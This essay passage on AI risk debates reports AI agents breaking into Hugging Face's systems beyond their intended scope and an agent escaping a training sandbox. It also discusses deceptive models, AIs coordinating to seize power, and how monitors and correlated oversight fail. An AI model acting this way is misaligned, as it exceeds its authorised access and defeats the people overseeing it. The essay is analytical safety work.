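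Another participant in the debate with Yudkowsky remarked that a machine built in America usually works when you take it to Australia. That is true of a bicycle, but an American hairdryer may burn out because Australian sockets supply about twice the voltage. Engineers can predict both results without a test because they know which differences between the countries affect each machine.

An AI may behave well, without any pretence, while people hold power over it, and then behave differently once they depend on it. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who has to decide how much of his kingdom to give each daughter before he abdicates. Researchers would still have this problem even if they could detect every lie, because the AI would not have lied.

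Barak would reply that nobody hands over the whole kingdom at once. A king could give each daughter a village, then a county, and take it back if she ruled badly. This seems right for most levels of power. But the gradual approach stops being informative once the king can no longer take anything back, and a daughter who understood this would know which grant was the last one. Barak accepts that such a point could come. He wrote that if AI systems ran much of the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, the damage could extend to human extinction. He hopes that by then people will have good ways to measure and predict the risk.

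### How long people would have to learn

Smaller failures help only if people have time to study them before the next generation of AI arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, told Barak that he too expected fairly continuous progress, but so fast that people would get few useful warnings. He did not expect to see an AI caught after it had schemed against the company that built it, seized the company's data centre or won its leaders' trust, and caused further trouble. If he expected such incidents, especially repeated ones, he would think people had several chances to learn how to control AIs that powerful.

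According to Barak, the fastest case would require each model to train its successor by itself, using less computing power than the last time. If the first model took eight months to train and each later one took half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series would take sixteen months. The fifth model would take two weeks, far less time than the Barings inquiry took.

He doesn't expect this, because new chips and data centres take time to build and he thinks AI will mostly help companies keep up the present pace. He also rejects a step in the book's story, in which a fictional AI called Sable turns dangerous during a sixteen-hour run on 200,000 chips. He argues that an alignment method that worked the day before would not completely fail after so short a run. If superintelligence needs a quite different design, he thinks it is probably further away. A commenter replied that a new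 idea could instead arrive soon and build on current systems.

The philosopher William MacAskill shares some of Barak's optimism but expects much faster progress. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years' progress, at recent rates, in one year. He puts the chance of something much more extreme at 10 to 20 percent. He considers this acceleration the main challenge and wants to slow it down. Even so, he has put the risk from AI at 1 to 10 percent, and favours many partial measures over relying entirely on a worldwide ban.

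In his criticism of the book, MacAskill argued that researchers can test AI systems across a wide range of situations. Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, answered that their view was easy to caricature. He said they claim that work on today's systems is insufficient for superintelligence, not that it is irrelevant.

MacAskill replied that this makes their confidence harder to understand. He asked how anyone could be so sure of failure if present work has some value and people can also use AI assistants and gain extra time. A critic answered that however varied the tests were, they would not include the situations that matter, where the AI really could take over.

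MacAskill is right on the narrow point that the impossibility of a perfect test justifies uncertainty about disaster rather than near-certainty of it. But the stakes would be enormous even if he were only slightly wrong. A 10 percent risk of permanently losing control is higher than most of the limits in Jones's model when AI brings only economic growth. Learning from smaller failures would have to reduce that risk quickly, while the technology was advancing several times faster than it does now.

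### An intrusion in July 2026

Most of this debate took place in 2025, and people can now compare the predictions with another year of experience. The relevant cases are those in which AI agents went beyond what their developers or users intended. Attacks by criminals who use AI as a tool are a separate category, because the AI may be doing exactly what its user wants.

One such case occurred at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI agents had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on and referred the matter to the police. Five days later, OpenAI identified the models as its own. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* calls the attack accidental.

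The agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. When Hugging Face published its account, it was still checking whether the agents had reached partner or customer data. It had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The failure had real victims and was far more serious than an agent faking a test score, but it was far less serious than a disaster.

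Barak could fairly cite the Hugging Face incident, because the failure was visible, it came well before any AI could have taken over the world, and people used AI to respond. An AI system helped raise the alarm, and others worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked the investigators' requests because the models couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face had to use a freely available model on its own machines instead.

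The intrusion also fits what Yudkowsky and Soares expect of the period before an unrecoverable failure. The agents were skilled enough to break in but not careful enough to avoid notice. Hugging Face closed the holes and replaced the stolen credentials, which makes a similar intrusion harder, but only OpenAI could change what the agents were inclined to do.

OpenAI says that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope its users authorise, after changes to its training that ranged from the initial data to the rewards. Barak had hoped for this kind of improvement from one generation to the next. However, Kokotajlo had warned him that alignment tests catch only some kinds of misalignment, so a model could do better on every test while the undetected kinds got worse.

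American lawmakers responded within days. On 23 July two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and named the intrusion as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report only a short list of events, and only when they happened outside structured testing. These events include ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, a model sabotaging an order to shut down or hiding its actions from monitors, and a loss of control.

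That is a poor way to learn from small failures. Airlines report near misses because investigators would otherwise have to wait for crashes. If Barak is right that AI will give many warnings of growing size, people can learn with the least harm from those that fall below such thresholds or occur during tests.

The escape from a training sandbox happened two months later, and OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models. This is more evidence that smaller failures can come first and that a company will sometimes stop because of one. Neither incident is the kind that Kokotajlo said would reassure him, in which an AI holds real power inside its own company for a while and then loses it. But both are closer to it than anything he and Barak could cite in 2025.

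### From April to December

Events that year also provided evidence about how long AI takes to move from one level of ability to the next. Barak, using hacking as his example, had expected noticeable intervals between AI matching a top human expert, a top team, and the best-equipped governments.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that an OpenAI model then became the second to finish. Nobody was actively defending the network in either case. AISI thought that such abilities were increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Developers may therefore reach a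 dangerous level of ability without aiming for it.

AISI then built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's design had undergone a security review. Both models broke in every time they completed a run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the speed of progress surprised AISI.

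The April and December networks were different, so the results don't show a rate of progress. Comparing two successive OpenAI models on the same tests is better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some of these tests, including attacks on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hardest network | Never solved | Solved in every completed run |
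| Irregular, easy tasks | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular, medium tasks | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular, hard tasks | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular, elite tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Irregular, longer attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Irregular's and AISI's figures describe the same pair of models. Irregular's look like the world Barak describes, in which a new model is considerably better than the last but still fails at many tasks, while AISI's look like Yudkowsky's, in which one model can never do something and its successor always can.

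Steady improvement at each step of a long task can produce a sudden rise in success at the whole task. If an attack takes 32 steps, and a model has an independent 90 percent chance of getting each one right, it will complete the attack about 3 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will do so about 72 percent of the time. Real attacks don't follow this calculation exactly, since a model can retry a step or find another way around it. But someone who tracked only completed attacks would see almost none before they became common. Counting the steps a model completed would give some warning of the rise.

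This partly supports Barak's side, because testers can count steps. But the warning would have been short, since only eight months passed between the first success on a weakly defended network and repeated success on a hardened one. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its "Critical" level for hacking, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that level.

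These tests measure what a model can do when asked to break in. Smaller failures also have to reveal whether it would break in unasked, which the tests don't measure.

### What would change their minds

Barak complained that the book's view was "anti empirical", because Yudkowsky and Soares could dismiss any good result as evidence from the period before. He asked what findings about current AIs would change their expectations.

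A commenter who shares their worries told him that either of two achievements would shift the commenter's expectations, but probably not the overall conclusion. The first is for models to come close to zero failures on safety tests that are within their abilities, which would mean they almost never delete a user's code, lie in their written reasoning or make a vulnerable person's delusions worse. The second is for researchers to fully explain the workings of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. Somebody else warned against aiming for zero failures, because researchers who drive down a measured rate will feel they are making progress whether or not they are.

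Barak has a point that no result on these tests could count in favour of optimism if many failures show that alignment is going badly and few failures show only that models have learned to hide them. Pessimists can answer this objection by naming evidence that a scheming model could not easily fake, as Kokotajlo did when he said that repeated, failed bids for power would encourage him. A method that correctly predicted how models behave in new kinds of situation would be even better evidence, and it wouldn't expose anyone to the danger of those bids.

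Barak has also said he would take the book's position more seriously if AI systems crossed some threshold and began to behave in a completely strategic way, or if somebody found a way to get ever more intelligence without more computing power. The second would be hard to miss, but the first could be difficult to detect because a completely strategic system would try to hide the change.

Barak was less definite about what should happen after a warning. When a reader asked him for the least worrying event that he would expect to lead to a pause in AI development, he did not name one. He said that there would be successes and failures along the way and that people would learn from them. A year later, an agent's escape from a sandbox led his employer to pause.

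## Whether many AI systems would fail together

A firm employs a thousand managers, each with a 2 percent chance of stealing $100,000 this year. If they act independently, about twenty of them will steal, and the firm will lose about $2 million. The standard deviation of the total is

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) × $100,000 ≈ $440,000,

so the firm can expect to lose between $1 million and $3 million in nearly every year, and can set the money aside.

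If the managers instead all act alike, so that either all of them steal or none do, the firm has a 98 percent chance of losing nothing and a 2 percent chance of losing $100 million. The average loss is still $2 million, but the firm may not survive the larger loss.

Even a weak correlation between the managers matters. Correlation here runs from 0, if managers act independently, to 1, if they always act alike. If the correlation between any two managers is only 0.1, the standard deviation of the firm's losses rises tenfold, to about $4.4 million. Ten independent managers who could each steal $10 million would produce the same spread.

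Human agents mostly fail separately, which is one reason society has survived their failures. AI agents may fail together, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, and rival companies train their models in similar ways.

### Rivals that hold one another in check

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) argued that the world already contains powerful agents with bad aims. His main example was China, which he considered badly misaligned and which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. Amazon was a milder example. Other states and firms hold both in check.

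Aschenbrenner expected the same to happen with AI. A dangerous system would appear among many other AI systems, some of which people could use against it. The United States and China would be very unlikely to put the same system in charge of their armed forces. A rogue AI would also need computers, so a navy could block chip shipments, and missiles could destroy data centres. He thought people would lose control permanently only if many different systems failed in a highly correlated way and deceived everyone for years, which he found implausible.

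Carlsmith replied in the same document that AI systems could fail together without any contact between them if nobody had worked out how to build a powerful AI that doesn't seek power. Every company that built a powerful AI would then build a misaligned one. Similarly, surgeons across Europe independently infected patients in the 1840s because none of them knew about germs. A partial solution might not help much, because if the safe methods made systems weaker or more expensive, the companies that used them would lose business to those that didn't.

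He also argued that rivals can balance one another without protecting anyone else. Humans compete constantly and no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees have still lost out to humans as a whole. Carlsmith imagines a world of powerful AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might be too evenly matched for any to defeat the others, while humans could no longer compete with any of them.

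A closer parallel is the European colonization of Africa. Between 1880 and 1914, the European powers prevented one another from dominating the continent, but together they took control of nearly all of it.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. The states that hold China in check are made up of people and need their populations to work and fight. A balance among AI systems would protect people only if some of the stronger systems were loyal to them, or if people had other advantages that kept them competitive. Carlsmith thought people might be able to play misaligned systems off against each other as a temporary fix. To win such a fight, people would have to give their own AI more resources and freedom, and it might then turn on them. Rulers who hired one band of mercenaries to drive out another ran the same risk.

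Even so, Carlsmith found some comfort in a world of many AI systems. He expected complicated bargaining between them and people, at least in the early stages, rather than a single bloc united against humanity.

Both men also estimated the chance that, if misaligned AI systems had already done more than $1 trillion of damage, nearly all humans would go on to lose power permanently. Carlsmith put it at 40 percent and Aschenbrenner at 20 percent. Their overall estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2070 were much further apart, at about 5 percent and 0.5 percent, mostly because Aschenbrenner doubted that such advanced systems would exist by then and thought that an AI takeover might turn out well.

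### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith later set out more carefully how many AI systems would have to go wrong. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability to disempower all humans if the holder or holders try.

| Kind | Who could disempower all humans | What would have to happen | How avoidable it is |
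|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other AIs | That agent tries | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | A group of agents that are able to act together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder to avoid, because people will probably need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | A group of agents that each seek power within a short period, without coordinating | All of them choose to do so in that period | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough |
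| Long-term correlation | A group of agents that each seek power over a long period, without coordinating | All of them choose to do so, and people fail to correct the early cases | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have more time to respond |

Relying on some AIs to stop another can leave people exposed to the whole group. If only AIs B, C and D are strong enough to stop AI A, people are safe from A alone but perhaps not from all four together. Carlsmith suggests relying where possible on tools that are not agents and on technology that people can verify for themselves. People could also deny the AIs any private way to communicate. He thinks this could be an important defence against systems that are only somewhat superhuman, but difficult to maintain against much more intelligent ones.

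Agents can also act at the same time without a shared plan, as depositors do in a bank run. A war or natural disaster could simultaneously improve many AIs' chances of seizing power. One AI's attempt could also prompt others to join in, either because they hoped to share in the victory or because they expected people to tighten controls if it failed. Lieutenant Colonel Tejero was similarly counting on others to join his coup attempt in Spain in 1981.

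Timing matters a great deal. If an AI escapes from a company in one country and another escapes elsewhere six months later, people may have dealt with the first before the second causes trouble. If the escapes are a few days apart, people may have to deal with both at once.

No human today could take over the world without the cooperation of other humans, so history doesn't show how a person would behave with a unilateral advantage. Large groups do have something like a coordination advantage, at least within a country, since a nation's soldiers could seize power if they all agreed to. Carlsmith asks how much of people's comfort with such groups depends on the members' good intentions rather than other things. With soldiers, a good deal of it depends on how hard it is for thousands of people to secretly agree to commit a crime.

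### Power through cooperation

Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that people who worry about superintelligence often misunderstand where power comes from. He writes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and if it means skill with abstract ideas, physicists ought to be running the world. Donald Trump is powerful because the American government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate.

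Patel accepts that an AI could seek power. But he notes that developers are making AI more intelligent by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that skill at these tasks has much to do with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, which he finds more likely than a single AI outthinking the world.

His argument supports LeCun's remark that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. If he is right, an AI is less likely to gain an advantage on its own, because an AI that nobody obeys can't do much with its intelligence. But if power comes from cooperation, agents that cooperate easily are a concern. One reader replied to Patel that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could work towards a common goal in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even detect. Humans have to bring together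 people with different talents and find somebody to lead them, whereas each copy of an AI could have both a physicist's knowledge and a politician's social skill.

Being identical doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. Lawyers on opposite sides of a case can use the same AI model, and each copy will help its own side. Copies that take their aims from their users will compete whenever their users do. Copies that acquired a hidden aim in training are more likely to share it, but that aim might be for each copy to benefit itself. The reader's objection is therefore strongest for hidden aims, the kind of misalignment that developers would find hardest to detect.

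For now, an AI would also need many people to cooperate with it, because people run the power stations, drive the lorries and carry the guns.

### Coups without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI systems and robots would remove an obstacle to coups if they could fully replace soldiers and officials. Anyone who stages a coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part. Established democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

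AI systems might be openly loyal to one person. Forethought imagines a head of state who insists, during a crisis, that military robots must obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never make clear which takes priority.

The chief executive of an AI company could also order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually a government could buy one of these systems for its army. Alternatively, a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design their own weapons or hack into other people's. Plotters would not need to control the entire armed forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

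In most of these cases, the AI systems would do exactly what the person they obeyed wanted, and he would be the agent who betrayed the voters. Disobedient soldiers have often stopped a coup, but perfect obedience would make thousands of machines act together. King Juan Carlos's phone calls in 1981 would have achieved nothing if the garrisons had consisted of robots that obeyed only the plotters.

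Such a coup might also be harder to reverse than an ordinary one. Forethought argues that a ruler could replace strikers, and even his own supporters, with AI, and that AI systems could keep pursuing his goals indefinitely.

All this would require AI far beyond that of 2025, including robots able to do nearly any physical job. Forethought thinks precautions could make the risk very low if work on them began at once. It recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments buy military AI from several independent providers. How much buying from several providers would help depends on how independent their systems are.

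### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI systems fail together, mostly by giving many language models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers.

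The comparison with random picking exaggerates the problem, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and human students would also tend to choose them. More worryingly, the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they had different designs and came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, about one applicant in 300 would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about one in five got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected could not count on being accepted by another.

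Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of statements were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

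independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent ones. (The same formula turns the firm's thousand managers into ten.) When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimated that panels of human judges were worth between four and six independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models. This comparison may be biased in the humans' favor, because many of the questions were ambiguous and other humans decided which answers were right.

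The gap between AI and human error correlations looks larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By Kohli's formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though on different questions.

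Correlations between pairs of systems may not show how likely all of them are to fail at once. Suppose three safety systems each fail half the time, and any two fail independently. If the third fails only when exactly one of the others does, all three never fail together. If it fails only when the other two both fail or both work, all three fail together a quarter of the time. Someone who checked the systems in pairs would see no difference between these cases.

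*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) looked for such joint failures among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted just over 2 percent. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. But the result suggests that adding providers protects people less than pairwise comparisons imply.

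These findings matter for Aschenbrenner's hope that people could use some AI systems to check others. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a false claim with probability p, and r is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both accept it is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

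In one set of tests on 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepted 10 percent of false claims, that change would reduce the share that both accept from 4.2 percent to 3.3 percent. Halving each model's error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce it to 2 percent. In the actual tests, mixing families made little difference to shared errors, and with one method it made them slightly more common.

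They also tested a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models each classify 61 as both larger and smaller than 72, both have made an error. But the method can't detect a shared error when both models consistently give the same false answer.

None of these studies measured whether AI systems would betray people together. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong isn't seeking power, and models with similar knowledge could still have different aims. Gray Swan found that some models cheat far more than others, so models do differ in how they behave. The studies are better evidence about oversight. If one model fails to notice that an AI is doing something dangerous, a second model from another company may well miss it too.

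### Why insurers are leaving AI out

Insurers have a financial interest in whether losses happen together. Suppose an insurer charges the firm with a thousand managers $2.5 million a year to cover theft. It makes a profit in most years if the managers act independently. But if they all act alike, one bad year takes forty years of premiums to cover, and it could happen in the first year.

Ordinary business policies long covered losses from AI because they did not exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American liability policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that approves a whole production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon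 said that the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*.

*Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even among clients with different AI providers.

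Insurers' caution is only weak evidence that AI systems will fail together, because insurers also have little history of AI losses to use in setting prices. As Lyons points out, they once excluded hacking losses similarly, then built a thriving business selling separate cover for them. It is also unclear how many insurers will use the new exclusion clauses. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, found that more insurers were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses, but that nobody yet knew how broad the exclusions would be.

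CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US government prepare to cover correlated AI losses too large for private insurers. The government would stand behind the insurers, much as the Bank of England stood behind other banks when Barings collapsed. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay. A government could help cover very large losses, but it could not help if the failure left the government itself powerless.

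### Losing control without a failure

People might also lose control without any AI system turning on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work. About 60 percent of American national income goes to labour. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and the customer has money because somebody else needs the customer's work.

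If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, people would lose wages and, with them, much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government that got its tax revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that kept people in charge would lose out to firms that didn't. The winners could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to defend the power they had left.

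People might grow richer during this process and so not notice how little they controlled. In a worse version, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

This resembles the first half of Christiano's scenario. His second half includes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, but the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked. A shop owner who replaces her bookkeeper with a cheaper and more honest AI makes a sensible decision, and so does the next owner who does it. The problem arises when nearly every employer has done the same with nearly every job.

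Governments that rely on oil revenue are a partial test of the argument, because they depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Many are autocratic, but Norway remained a democracy after it discovered a large oilfield in 1969. Good institutions can therefore survive a source of income that doesn't depend on most people's labour. However, Norway had those institutions before it found oil, and it still needed Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police and army.

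The claim that the loss would be permanent is the least certain part. As long as voters control the police and the army, they can tax AI companies, break them up or take them over. For the loss to be permanent, people would have to lose most of these powers before using any of them effectively, even though the process might take decades. Kulveit and colleagues explain how that could happen but don't show how likely it is. The slow pace would give people time to respond, though a response might never seem urgent.

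Their argument changes the third premise of the reply to LeCun, which holds that some failure of superhuman AI could be unrecoverable. In their scenario, no agent has to turn on its principal, so P(F), the chance that one does, could be zero for every AI system. The formula P(U) = P(F) × P(U | F) would then give a zero chance of an unrecoverable failure even as people permanently lost control.

The premise should therefore be that either a failure of superhuman AI or a series of delegations that each seemed reasonable could leave people permanently unable to regain control. This broader version is easier to accept in one respect, because it doesn't require any AI to be malicious or strong enough to take over alone. But it is harder to check, because a record that counted each agent's failures separately could show none even as people lost control.
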